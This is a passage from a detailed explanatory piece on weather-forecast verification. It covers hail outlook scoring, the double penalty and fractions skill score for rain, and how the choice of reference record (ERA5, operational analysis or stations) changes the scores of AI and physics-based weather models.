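The probabilities in the official outlooks can also look too high. Forecasters draw lines on a map at 5%, 15%, 30% and so on, and a scorer has to decide what the forecast is between the lines. The center gives every point the value of the innermost line around it, so a point just outside the 15% line gets 5%. Herman and colleagues found that the hail and wind outlooks were well calibrated when scored this way against reports. When they interpolated between the lines instead, as many readers probably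 do, the outlooks were too high at most levels. Interpolation still raised the skill score for hail from 7.6% to 9.6%, because hail was generally more frequent close to the higher line.

### Practically perfect forecasts

Nobody can predict a day ahead exactly which towns will have hail, so even an excellent outlook will score far below perfect. Researchers therefore compare outlooks with a "practically perfect" forecast, meant to be the map a forecaster would have drawn with advance knowledge of the reports. To make it, they mark every grid square that had a report and spread each mark over its surroundings with a bell-shaped curve, usually with a standard deviation of 120 km.

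On a grid of 80 km squares, the smoothing distance of 120 km is 1.5 squares. Wendt and Jirak's smoothing formula gives a square with hail and none around it a probability of 1/(2π × 1.5²), or 7%. The square next to it gets 5.7%, and a square 240 km away gets 1%. The benchmark thus gives 7% to a place where hail certainly fell, and it reaches high values only where many neighbouring squares have reports.

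This method assumes that a forecaster could never place hail more precisely than the curve does. It also uses the same curve in every direction and on every day, although a narrow line of storms along a front may be easier to place than scattered afternoon storms. Most importantly, it treats squares without reports as squares without hail. If a forecaster correctly predicts hail over empty ranchland and nobody reports it, the benchmark leaves that hail out, and the forecast looks worse for including it.

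Melick and colleagues built the benchmark from each of their three records in turn and scored the forecasts against it, from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for identical maps. Most days scored 0.5–0.7 with reports or filtered radar, and roughly a quarter less with unfiltered radar, even though unfiltered radar had given the best critical success index. Recording more hail gives a yes-or-no forecast more hits and fewer false alarms, but it also makes low forecast probabilities look too low.

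*Determining Missed Events when Evaluating Probabilistic Convective Outlooks* (Hitchens and Jirak, 2018) notes that several studies have used practically perfect forecasts to judge the center's outlooks. One of them, *Evaluation of the Storm Prediction Center's Convective Outlooks*, found that skill rose continually from 1999 to 2011. This benchmark helps when comparing years because it is lower in a year with fewer qualifying reports. But it can't correct for a change in how people report hail, since it comes from the same reports.

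### Why forecasters still use reports

Herman and colleagues list many of these faults but still treat the reports as the truth. They call this sensible because the reports cover the whole country continuously and researchers generally regard them as the best record available, except for individual storms studied more closely. Using the center's usual method also let them compare their results with its internal statistics.

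Radar has problems too. The algorithm's designers based it on a small sample of storms from Oklahoma and Florida, and mountains block the beam in parts of the West. Two studies that Wendt and Jirak cite found no radar threshold that reliably identified hail of 2 inches or more, so radar can't yet replace reports for scoring significant hail. Both researchers work at the center, which still verified its hail outlooks with local reports when they published in 2021. One of their aims was to find out whether radar could help.

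Scoring forecasts against reports rewards forecasters for giving a lower probability over sparsely populated land than over a city with the same chance of hail. A rancher on that land deciding whether to move cattle would then get a probability that is too low.

Allen and Tippett would rather improve the reports than give them up. They suggest that observers send a photograph of the hailstone next to a ruler or a common object so that someone else can check its size.

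## Rain forecast in slightly the wrong place

The Storm Prediction Center's 25-mile circles are so large that misplacing a hailstorm by a few miles seldom changes the result. Weather models forecast rain on much finer grids, some with cells a few kilometres wide. If a shower falls one cell away from where the model put it, a scorer who checks every cell separately counts a miss where the rain fell and a false alarm where it was forecast, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast of no rain would have made only one error.

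*Forecast verification* gives the example of a model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Most standard scores would rate the forecast as poor, although it could be very valuable to someone writing the public forecast. That person reads the map as "thunderstorms around here", but the scorer checks for thunderstorms in exactly the predicted cells.

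### Two errors instead of one

In a row of seven cells, rain falls in cell 3, but the model forecasts it in cell 4. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the model's squared errors add up to 2, while a forecast of no rain in any cell would total 1. In *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, a blog post from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Haiden and Lledó (2023) argue that the forecast with the misplaced shower is still more valuable, especially if the displacement is small.

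A blurred forecast of 0.5 in both cells 3 and 4 does better than either, with a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, Goeber and Wilson work through a similar case with a wider rain area, where the sharp forecast beats the blurred one only if it overlaps more than three-quarters of the real rain area.

If the rain is equally likely to fall in either of two cells, a probability of 0.5 for each is a good forecast. But a model's rain map shows amounts, and half the amount in each cell means lighter rain over twice the area, which no one expects.

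The advantage of blurring depends on the correlation r between the forecast and observed maps. If both have the right average, the mean squared error is lowest when the forecast varies only r times as much as the observations. With a correlation of 0.5, halving the variability of a realistic forecast cuts its mean squared error by 25%. (AI weather models trained to minimise squared error produce blurred maps for the same reason.)

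A blurred forecast can also get a better yes-or-no score. In another of Goeber and Wilson's examples, heavy rain falls in one of nine cells. One forecast puts the right amount in a neighbouring cell, and the other spreads it over four cells, including the right one.

| | Heavy rain in the wrong cell | Light rain in four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, 1 mm threshold | 0 | 1 |
| Misses, 1 mm threshold | 1 | 0 |
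| False alarms, 1 mm threshold | 1 | 3 |
| Gilbert's measure corrected for luck, 1 mm threshold | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Gilbert's measure corrected for luck, 4 mm threshold | −0.06 | 0 |

The blurred forecast scores better at both thresholds, although it makes the rain area four times too large and contains no heavy rain. Goeber and Wilson say that the better choice depends on the user. Someone who would lose a lot from unexpected light rain should prefer the blurred forecast, while someone who needs to know that heavy rain is possible may prefer the sharp one.

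### Finer models with worse scores

The double penalty became a practical problem when forecasting centres moved to finer grids. A coarse model spreads a shower over a large cell, but a fine one shows it in sharp detail, often in slightly the wrong place. In *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?*, Mass, Ovens and colleagues (2001) reviewed earlier studies in which people had judged forecasts by eye, and concluded that grids of 10 km or less generally gave more realistic weather. In their full study, published the next year, they warned that more realistic forecasts would not necessarily score significantly better.

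This is still a problem. Gascon (2025) compared ECMWF's 9 km model with an experimental 4.4 km version, using the heaviest 1% of daily rainfall totals at weather stations. The finer model was significantly better in the mountains in autumn and winter, but slightly worse in spring and summer, though that loss was not statistically significant. Gascon suggests the double penalty only as a possible cause. This explanation would fit the seasons, since mountains largely determine where winter rain falls, while summer showers can form in many places.

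### Comparing neighbourhoods

Neighbourhood verification compares the area around each cell instead of the cell alone. The best-known version is the fractions skill score, or FSS, which Roberts and Lean, in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events* (2008), developed at the UK's Met Office. The scorer picks a rainfall threshold and marks each cell as wet or dry on both the forecast map and the observed map. Around each cell, the scorer then draws a square window and works out the fraction of cells in it that are wet. With Pf for the forecast fraction and Po for the observed fraction,

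FSS = 1 − Σ(Pf − Po)² / (ΣPf² + ΣPo²),

where the sums run over all cells. The denominator is the largest squared error these fractions could produce, which happens when the forecast and observed rain never overlap. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

In the seven-cell row, windows of one cell give 1 − 2/(1 + 1) = 0. Windows of three cells give these fractions:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
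|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed fraction | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast fraction | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The fractions differ only in cells 2 and 5, so the squared errors add up to 2/9. In each row, the squared fractions add up to 3/9, so the score is 1 − (2/9)/(6/9) = 0.67. With five-cell windows, the score rises to 0.80. A forecast of no rain scores 0 with any window size, so it no longer beats the misplaced shower.

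*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) points out that the window removes the double penalty only for displacements smaller than the window. If the model had put the shower three cells away, three-cell windows would still give 0.

Researchers still use the score for this purpose, for example in *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026), a paper about an AI method.

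### A 1 km model against a 12 km model

Roberts and Lean ran the Met Office's model with grids of 12, 4 and 1 km for 40 forecast periods on ten days in the summers of 2003 and 2004. All three versions started from the same 12 km data, so the grid was the main difference between them. The researchers compared four-hour rainfall totals with radar on a common 5 km grid.

They called a forecast useful at a given scale if its FSS reached 0.5 plus half the fraction of the map that was wet. The table gives the smallest window width at which each model reached this threshold.

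| Rain compared | 12 km model | 1 km model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 mm | 17 km | 14 km |
| Wettest 25% of the map | 33 km | 27 km |
| Wettest 5% of the map | 84 km | 65 km |

The 1 km model was better at all but the smallest scales, and the gain was largest for localised rain. Roberts and Lean write that scoring only at the grid scale would have missed the improvement and might even have made the 1 km model look worse.

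A finer grid didn't always help. The 4 km model was no better than the 12 km one at placing the wettest areas, because 4 km cells are too large to simulate showers properly but too small for the usual approximations. The window size at which forecasts became useful also varied widely. On August 3, 2004, the 1 km model was useful with windows of about 15 km or more, and the 12 km model with windows of about 40 km or more. On April 27, when every version put the rain in the wrong place, the 1 km model needed windows of about 180 km and the 12 km model about 160 km.

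The score can also show that a finer model is really worse. In *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF*, Lledó, Haiden and colleagues compared 9 km and 4.5 km forecasts of Storm Ciara's clouds in February 2020. In a region of small clouds, the two scored about the same cell by cell, but the 4.5 km forecast scored better with larger windows. Along the storm's front, the 9 km forecast scored better with every window size, because the finer model made the front too wide.

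### Comparing whole rain areas

Object-based methods treat each area of rain as a single object that can be in the wrong place, the wrong size or too wet. Ebert and McBride's contiguous rain area method, published in 2000, is an early example. The scorer outlines connected areas where rainfall exceeds a threshold, pairs each forecast area with an observed one, and slides the forecast area across the map until it best fits the observed one. The distance moved is the position error. The scorer can also compare the two areas' size, average rainfall and peak rainfall.

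The method also divides the squared error into parts. Suppose 4 mm falls in cell 3 and the model forecasts 6 mm in cell 4. The mean squared error over the two cells is (16 + 36)/2 = 26. Moving the forecast to cell 3 reduces it to (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so displacement accounts for 24 of the 26. The method splits the remaining 2 into error in the total amount of rain and error in its pattern.

Developers can see from this what to fix in a model, which they can't see from a single score. But Roberts and Lean point out that the forecast has to be fairly good, or it won't be clear which forecast area belongs with which observed one. The scorer also has to decide how much rain counts as an area and how far apart two areas can be and still match. If the allowed distance is large, what would otherwise count as a miss and a false alarm counts as one storm forecast in the wrong place.

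### Choosing the window afterwards

The main criticism of neighbourhood scores is that each window size defines a new event. A one-cell window tests whether it rained in that cell. A 50 km window tests how much of the surrounding 50 km square was wet, and a window that covers the whole map tests only the total wet area. Methods that use the same window can also have different criteria for a good forecast. Ebert, in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*, explains that one method requires the right average rainfall in the window, while the FSS requires the right frequency of events. If 4 mm of rain falls in one cell and the forecast spreads it evenly over four cells in the same window, the average is right, but the frequency is wrong at a 4 mm threshold because each forecast cell has only 1 mm.

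Roberts and Lean illustrate the score with a band of rain one cell wide that covers 1% of the map, which makes the pass mark 0.505. If the forecast band is d cells away from the observed band and the window is n cells wide, the score is 1 − d/n when n is larger than d, and 0 otherwise. Widening the window beyond d raises the score, so anyone who chooses the window after seeing the results can make almost any forecast pass.

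| Band misplaced by | 1-cell window | 3-cell window | 7-cell window | 23-cell window | 43-cell window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 0 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 3 cells | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 11 cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 21 cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

All four forecasts pass with the widest window. If the forecast and observed maps have the same number of wet cells, the score reaches 1 when the windows are large enough, wherever the rain fell. Comparing the wettest 5% of each map makes the numbers equal, so every forecast scored that way will pass at some window size.

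Practitioners usually publish scores for many windows, so that readers can look up the scale that matters to them. Lledó and colleagues report scores for ECMWF's rain forecasts at scales up to about 200 km, for four thresholds and lead times up to ten days. For December 2019, forecasts of at least 1 mm a day over Europe were useful at nearly all scales and lead times, but forecasts of at least 20 mm a day were useful only at large scales and short lead times.

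Roberts and Lean's rule goes further by fixing the pass mark and reporting the smallest scale at which a forecast reaches it. Nearly every forecast passes at some scale, so the informative result is the scale itself, which is 65 km for one model and 84 km for another. For a narrow band of rain on a large map, this useful scale is about twice the distance between the forecast band and the observed one, so it also has a physical meaning.

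Users can also set the scale in advance. Roberts and Lean suggest that forecasts at a scale of 50 km may be useful for predicting floods, while running a 1 km model to forecast at 100 km may be a waste of resources. A flood agency that chooses its scale before the season starts has fixed the definition of the event, much as Wilson recommends for any precipitation forecast.

Besides choosing the window, the scorer chooses whether to count wet or dry cells, and Lledó and colleagues note that this changes the FSS. In the seven-cell row, the forecast that scored 0 on single wet cells scores 0.83 on single dry ones.

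### Flaws in the score itself

Roberts and Lean described their pass mark as the score of a forecast that gives every cell a probability equal to the overall frequency of rain. Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, show that this description is wrong, because the derivation uses that uniform forecast in the numerator and a random yes-or-no forecast in the denominator. If 1% of the map is wet, a uniform forecast of 1% scores about 0.02 on single cells, far below the pass mark of 0.505.

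Antonio and Aitchison propose comparing each forecast with a random one that has the right number of wet cells, and recalculating this benchmark for each window size. They tested this on ECMWF rain forecasts for East Africa. The forecast for the evening of March 15, 2019 passed the old test with windows about 2,000 km wide, even though at that scale it tended to put rain where the observations had least. It beat the random benchmark only with windows under about 200 km. Another forecast passed the old test at about 1,500 km but never beat the random benchmark. A third beat it at every scale, although it failed the old test below about 100 km.

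These examples undermine the idea that a forecast is useful at every scale above some minimum. They don't invalidate Roberts and Lean's comparison of the two grids, because Antonio and Aitchison accept the old pass mark as a way to estimate how far a forecast has misplaced the rain.

The FSS can also reward forecasting too much rain. Suppose a forecaster knows that rain will fall in either cell 3 or cell 4, with equal probability. Picking one cell gives a single-cell FSS of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Forecasting rain in both always gives 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) shows that the FSS generally rewards forecasting too much rain unless the forecast matches the observations very closely or the windows are very large. Antonio also finds that the FSS still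 tends to favour overly smooth forecasts, though less than the other neighbourhood score he examined.

Antonio's remedy for the first problem is to compare the wettest few per cent of each map, so that forecasting more rain brings no advantage, but this changes the event again. In Roberts and Lean's trial, the 12 km model forecast so little heavy rain that it never passed at a threshold of 16 mm, and it scored just 0.05 with windows over 100 km. When they compared the wettest 5% of each map instead, the same model passed at 84 km. The second result shows that the model was fairly good at placing the heaviest rain, but the first is more relevant to people who need to know whether 16 mm is coming.

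### Keeping the event at the rain gauge

Another approach applies the window only to the forecast. The scorer treats the forecast cells around a rain gauge as equally likely forecasts for the gauge itself, so if a third of them are wet, the chance of rain there is 33%. The scorer then uses a proper score to compare that probability with what the gauge recorded. The event is still rain at the gauge, whatever the size of the window.

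In the seven-cell row, with a gauge in every cell, three-cell windows reduce the total squared error from 2 to 0.67. The error then rises to 0.80 with five-cell windows and 0.86 with seven-cell windows, closer to the 1 that a no-rain forecast would get. Trying several windows and reporting the best result would still make the forecast look a little better than it is, but enlarging the window no longer guarantees a pass.

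*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) used this approach to compare HRRR, a conventional US model with 3 km cells, with GraphCast, an AI model with cells about 25 km wide. They checked 973 runs of each model, from January 2022 to August 2024, against US weather stations. Their score combines Brier scores for many rainfall thresholds. For extreme rain, they counted only amounts that rainfall at a station exceeds about 1% of the time.

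GraphCast predicted extreme rain better than HRRR at every lead time up to 48 hours when the researchers used just the one cell at each station. When they used an area of about 21 by 27 km for both models, HRRR was better at short lead times but not at longer ones. That comparison favours HRRR, because the area contains 63 HRRR cells, enough to produce a probability, but only one GraphCast cell. The pattern was the same with areas of about 63 by 81 km, which contain nine GraphCast cells.

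## AI weather models: which record of the weather counts as true

Loveday and Hertneky checked GraphCast against weather stations, but most tests of AI weather models use a gridded record with a value for every part of the globe. No network of instruments covers the globe, so a physical model fills the gaps. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the centre blends readings from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with a short-range forecast. Meteorologists call the result an analysis, and the next forecast starts from it. A reanalysis does the same for past decades, using one version of the model throughout.

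Developers train AI weather models on these records. GraphCast, for example, takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Its developers train it to bring that prediction closer to the record. For longer forecasts, they feed its output back in. They then test it on later years, usually against a record of the same kind. Such a model therefore predicts the next entry in the record, which can differ from what a thermometer will show.

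*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the leading current models, developed by Google. Google trained the model on ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, for 1959–2015 and on ECMWF's operational data for later years. The training data also included satellite images, rainfall estimates and readings from surface stations.

### Three records of the same weather

| Record | Where it comes from | What a temperature value represents |
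|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | An older version of ECMWF's model, the same for all years, blended with observations | A grid cell about 31 km wide, every hour |
| Operational analysis | The starting point of ECMWF's forecasts, from the model version then in use | A grid cell about 9 km wide, every six hours |
| Weather station | A thermometer | One point, at the time of the report |

A 31 km cell in the Alps can contain both a valley town and a glacier, and its value may match neither. Researchers usually convert both gridded records to the same grid before comparing them, but this can't restore detail that ERA5 never had. According to *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023), the operational analysis can be expected to keep smaller and more intense weather features even after the conversion.

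Researchers disagree about which gridded record is closer to the truth. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) assumes that ERA5, which ECMWF produces after the fact, is generally closer. Wessel and colleagues prefer the operational analysis because it uses a newer model, more observations and a finer grid.

*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) calls it standard practice to score each model against its own analysis. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark whose data many later studies use, scores ECMWF's physical model against the operational analysis and AI models against ERA5. If ECMWF's forecast were scored against ERA5, it would have an error at time zero, before it had forecast anything. The convention is fair to each model, but two models in the same table may be scored on different events.

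### The same forecasts against different records

Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts of record heat in 2022 against all three records of the weather. They compared two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Each ensemble is a set of 50 to 64 parallel forecasts, and the share that exceed a threshold is the forecast probability of exceeding it. For the gridded records, the threshold was the highest ERA5 temperature for that place, month and hour in 1979–2017. The table compares the AI ensembles' Brier scores for record heat with those of ECMWF's ensemble. Where it gives two figures, the first is for WeatherNext 2.

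| Record used as the truth | 72 hours ahead (night over most land) | 84 hours ahead (day over most land) |
|---|---|---|
| Operational analysis | AI better by 24% and 21% | AI better |
| ERA5 | AI worse | AI better |
| 5,778 stations | AI better by 10% and 7% | AI better by 19% and 16% |

The two gridded records often disagree about which events happened. ERA5 has 622,799 record-breaking cases in 2022 and the operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. This is partly because both counts use thresholds from ERA5. Where the operational analysis is usually warmer than ERA5, it can exceed the ERA5 record on a day that is not exceptional compared with other days in the operational analysis.

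Most of the AI models' losses against ERA5 came from cases that were record-breaking only in the operational analysis. Both models had trained on that analysis, and they gave these cases much higher probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble did. The same forecasts therefore counted as hits against the operational analysis and false alarms against ERA5. By contrast, a version of GenCast that had trained only on ERA5 clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble on ERA5 in tests for 2020, but came last against the operational analysis.

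A simple statistical adjustment can have a similar effect. Forecasting centres routinely correct their ensembles for past errors, and the researchers did this to ECMWF's ensemble. They then scored forecasts of all temperatures, not just extremes, against ERA5. The corrected ensemble beat both AI models when they had fitted the correction to ERA5, but did no better than the uncorrected ensemble when they had fitted it to the operational analysis.

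Calibration also depends on which dataset counts as the true weather. Measured against the operational analysis, heat records happened 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted and 1.48 times as often as ECMWF's ensemble predicted. The AI ensembles' spread also matched their errors well. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles' spread was much too small, and they looked about as overconfident as ECMWF's ensemble.

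The station results support the AI models, and they avoid the mismatched thresholds because each station's record values came from its own history. But the results aren't fully independent of the two gridded datasets, which both include station readings.

Wessel and colleagues also applied the Brier score correction for faulty records, treating each gridded record in turn as the truth and the other as an imperfect observation of it. The AI models scored better both times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when ERA5 is the assumed truth, the corrected score only estimates the score against ERA5. Calculating that score directly put ECMWF ahead for record-breaking weather at 72 hours. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the correction uses the same error rates for all forecasts below 10%, where most forecasts of a rare event fall.

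Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result for AI on ERA5 in *Beyond the record*. They tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, at lead times of two to ten days. The AI models beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. When the researchers switched from ERA5 to the operational analysis, the AI models largely kept their advantage on the more extreme heat records.

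The two studies tested different events, which may explain why their results differ. Van Velthoven and colleagues used grid cells six times as wide, which smooth out the mountains where the gridded records differ most. They also set one threshold per month for midnight and noon UTC together, so a warm night seldom counts as a heat record. Wessel and colleagues found the AI models behind on night-time records.

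Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the record could reverse the ranking. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), however, found broadly consistent results with ERA5 and the operational analysis. Its method recalibrates all forecasts in the same way before comparing them, which may remove much of the systematic difference between the records.

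Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared seven AI models with 458 weather stations in India. Errors in temperature and wind were 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Six of the models had their smallest errors against ERA5, which they were all trained on. The seventh, Aurora, was trained on data from several centres and had its smallest errors against ECMWF's operational data.

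Gupta and colleagues conclude that tests on reanalysis can overstate skill. But some of the extra error measured at weather stations would remain even with a perfect forecast for each grid cell, because a station's temperature can differ from the cell's. If a forecast is typically wrong by 1.5°C for the cell, and the station typically differs from the cell by 1°C, independently of the forecast error, the combined error is √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.8°C, which is 20% more than the error for the cell.

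### Training on squared error

The double penalty that favours blurred rain maps also affects training. Suppose hot air has an even chance of reaching a town, where it would bring 40°C instead of 34°C. A forecast of 37°C has a squared error of 9 either way. A forecast of 40°C has a squared error of either 0 or 36, which averages 18. A model trained on squared error therefore learns to forecast 37°C, a temperature that will not occur. If the local record is 38°C, the model does not forecast a new record, although the chance of one is 50%.

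The 37°C forecast is correct as a forecast of the average, but it looks wrong to a scorer who reads it as the most likely temperature. It looks even worse to a scorer who checks only the days that reached 40°C, because it is 3°C too low on all of them, while a forecaster who says 40°C every time looks perfect.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI models trained this way underestimated record-breaking weather compared with ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues object that the comparison mixes two kinds of forecast. ECMWF's single forecast is one possible course of the weather, so it doesn't shrink towards the average as the AI forecasts do. Wessel and colleagues found that when heat records occurred, the single forecast was above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble more than 80% of the time. Their objection shows that this comparison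 is a poor test of whether AI models can handle unprecedented weather, but it doesn't show that they can.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, changed the training penalty to remove the reward for blurring. Take weather patterns of one size, and let their real variability be 1. If the forecast's variability is s and its correlation with the real weather is r, the mean squared error is

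s² + 1 − 2sr = (s − 1)² + 2s(1 − r).

The first term on the right penalises the wrong amount of variability, and the second penalises patterns in the wrong place. A model can shrink the second term by reducing s, which is why blurring pays. The new penalty replaces the s in that term with s² or 1, whichever is larger:

(s − 1)² + 2 max(s², 1)(1 − r).

When the correlation is 0.5, halving the variability cuts the ordinary penalty by a quarter, as it did for the rain maps, but raises the new penalty from 1 to 1.25. The new penalty is lowest when s = 1, whatever the correlation. The researchers apply the new penalty separately to patterns of each size, because small patterns are harder to predict and blur first.

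They retrained GraphCast with this penalty and report that its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the first is the scale at which the original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real variation, and the second is the scale at which the new model's long forecasts began to contain too much variation.

In forecasts of tropical cyclones from summer 2022, the original model made the storms too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times. The new version kept them about as strong as in the operational analysis and predicted their positions equally well. But that analysis also shows cyclones as weaker than observers report, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still underestimate their strength.

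Probabilistic models avoid the problem by producing many possible outcomes. GenCast does this by diffusion, which turns random noise into a weather map step by step. WeatherNext 2 and 3 train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up Brier scores over all possible thresholds. For two ensemble members, the training penalty is their average distance from the outcome minus half the distance between them. In the heat example, the penalty is 3 if both members always predict 37°C. If each member independently predicts 34°C or 40°C with equal probability, the average distance from the outcome and the average distance between the members are both 3, so the average penalty falls to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

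Individual maps can still look unrealistic, because the penalty is mostly calculated one place at a time. Rasp and colleagues show individual rain maps from WeatherNext 3 with hexagonal patterns that come from the model's internal grid. They report that the model's probabilities are largely free of such faults.

### Calibrated ensembles that look overconfident

A common test of an ensemble compares its spread with the error of its average forecast. If the members differ from their average by about 1°C, the average should be wrong by about 1°C. But a station's reading differs from the temperature of its grid cell because of local terrain and thermometer error, and the spread of an ensemble that forecasts the cell doesn't include those differences.

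Suppose an ensemble is perfectly calibrated for the grid cell, and the difference between the station's temperature and the cell's has a standard deviation of 1°C and is independent of the forecast. If this difference and the forecast error are both normally distributed and the ensemble is large, scoring the ensemble at the station gives these results.

| Ensemble spread | Error at the station | Spread divided by error | Station readings inside the 90% range |
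|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 1.12°C | 0.45 | 54% |
| 1°C | 1.41°C | 0.71 | 76% |
| 2°C | 2.24°C | 0.89 | 86% |
| 4°C | 4.12°C | 0.97 | 89% |

The apparent overconfidence is greatest when the ensemble's spread is small, usually at short lead times. WeatherNext 3 may show this effect. At stations kept out of its training, its gridded temperature forecasts had large errors at first, which fell sharply as the ensemble spread out. Rasp and colleagues think the likely cause is a mismatch between the starting analysis and the stations.

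*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) sets out the standard correction, which subtracts the variance of the observation error from the mean squared error. In the second row, the squared error is 2 and the observation error variance is 1, which leaves 1, the square of the spread. For an ensemble of n members, the scorer also multiplies the squared spread by (n + 1)/n, or 1.02 for 50 members, because the average of a small ensemble is uncertain.

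The correction assumes that observations are right on average and that their errors are unrelated to the forecast. The second assumption is doubtful when the scorer treats an analysis as the truth, because the analysis contains a short-range forecast from a model that may share the tested model's faults. The scorer also has to know the size of the observation error, including the difference between a measurement at one point and the value for a whole grid cell. If the scorer overestimates this error, the correction can hide a forecast's overconfidence.

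An ensemble can be unreliable even when its spread matches its error. Dirkson and Buehner show that two faults can cancel. The members may vary too much from day to day, but also be more like one another than like the real weather. Adjusting the spread of such an ensemble can improve the test result while making the forecasts worse.

The corrected result also applies to the grid cell rather than the station. Someone who wants the temperature at the station faces the extra uncertainty, so the uncorrected result is the right one for them. WeatherNext 3 has a separate output that forecasts temperature and humidity at a point, using the point's elevation and whether it is on land or at sea. At stations kept out of training, this output reduced the temperature CRPS at short lead times by up to 30% compared with WeatherNext 2 and 40% compared with ECMWF's ensemble. Some of that gain probably comes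 from forecasting the right event, the temperature at the station, rather than from modelling the weather better.

### Rain

Reanalysis is least reliable as ground truth for rain, because most of its rainfall values come from the physical model. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, warns that observations poorly constrain surface precipitation in the ERA5 reanalysis. WeatherBench 2 still scored every model's precipitation forecasts against ERA5.

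According to Gupta and colleagues, ERA5 uses no precipitation data from India. The AI models they tested had rainfall distributions close to ERA5's, but compared with Indian rain gauges in 2024, the models forecast too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain. Wind and sparse coverage can also make the gauges record too little rain.

Rasp and colleagues used three other records. In the table, the reductions in CRPS compared with WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble are largest at early lead times.

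| Record used as the truth | Rainfall total | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| IMERG, a global satellite estimate | 6 hours | 60% |
| MRMS, US radar adjusted to rain gauges | 6 hours | 30% |
| Rain gauges | 24 hours | 10% |

The reductions aren't directly comparable, because the gauge totals cover a longer period and the records cover different places. WeatherNext 3 was also trained on IMERG, which gave it an advantage when IMERG was the reference. It has two rain outputs, one trained on IMERG and the other on PARDIG, Google's own estimate based on satellite radar. The IMERG output scored better than the PARDIG output against IMERG, worse against US radar and about the same against 24-hour gauge totals.

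When scored on IMERG, WeatherNext 3 was also better calibrated than the two older systems, which both looked overconfident. Its training may partly explain this too. The researchers tested only up to 4 mm of rain in six hours because heavier rain was too rare to test reliably, so these results don't establish how well it forecasts floods.

*Prithvi-Precip* (2026) describes radar adjusted to gauges as one of the most reliable continuous records of rain, but the US radar record it uses covers only the contiguous states. The researchers therefore also tested the model against records from 524 automatic stations in Brazil.

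### Why developers still use reanalysis

The main argument for reanalysis is that ERA5 has a value everywhere, while surface stations are scarce in oceans, deserts and many poorer countries. One of the two main station datasets that Rasp and colleagues used had about 15,000 stations in 2024, mostly in Europe and North America. An average over stations is therefore a poor measure of forecast accuracy in the rest of the world.

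Sparse station coverage also caused strong biases in places such as the Andes and the Himalayas when Google first trained WeatherNext 3's point forecasts on station data. Testing on randomly withheld stations would not have revealed these biases, since those stations are also mostly in well-observed regions. Google greatly reduced the biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour, with values taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data, and scores at withheld stations did not get worse.

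ERA5 is also consistent over time because it uses one model version for all years, although the observations that go into it still change. ECMWF upgrades its operational model periodically, most recently in May 2026, and an upgrade can cause a jump in the analysis that looks like a change in forecast skill. ERA5 also makes AI models easier to compare. AIMIP requires every model to train only on ERA5 from 1979 to 2014 and scores all of them against ERA5, so differences in training data can't explain the ranking.

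These reasons support using reanalysis to develop and compare models, but a forecasting service also needs to know how a model performs in use. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) warns that a model that beats ECMWF's model when scored on ERA5 may not do so in daily operation, where both the starting data and the data used as truth are different. It also notes that ECMWF reports scores against both analyses and observations. *WeatherReal* (2024) provides a benchmark built from station readings for the same purpose.

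ERA6 will replace ERA5. According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), the first part, covering 2007 onwards, should appear towards the end of 2027. Some heat records in ERA5 will probably not be records in ERA6, so a model's score could change after the switch because of the new reanalysis. Scoring the same forecasts against both reanalyses would show how much of the change comes from the switch.

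## Bets on tomorrow's high temperature: one station, several answers

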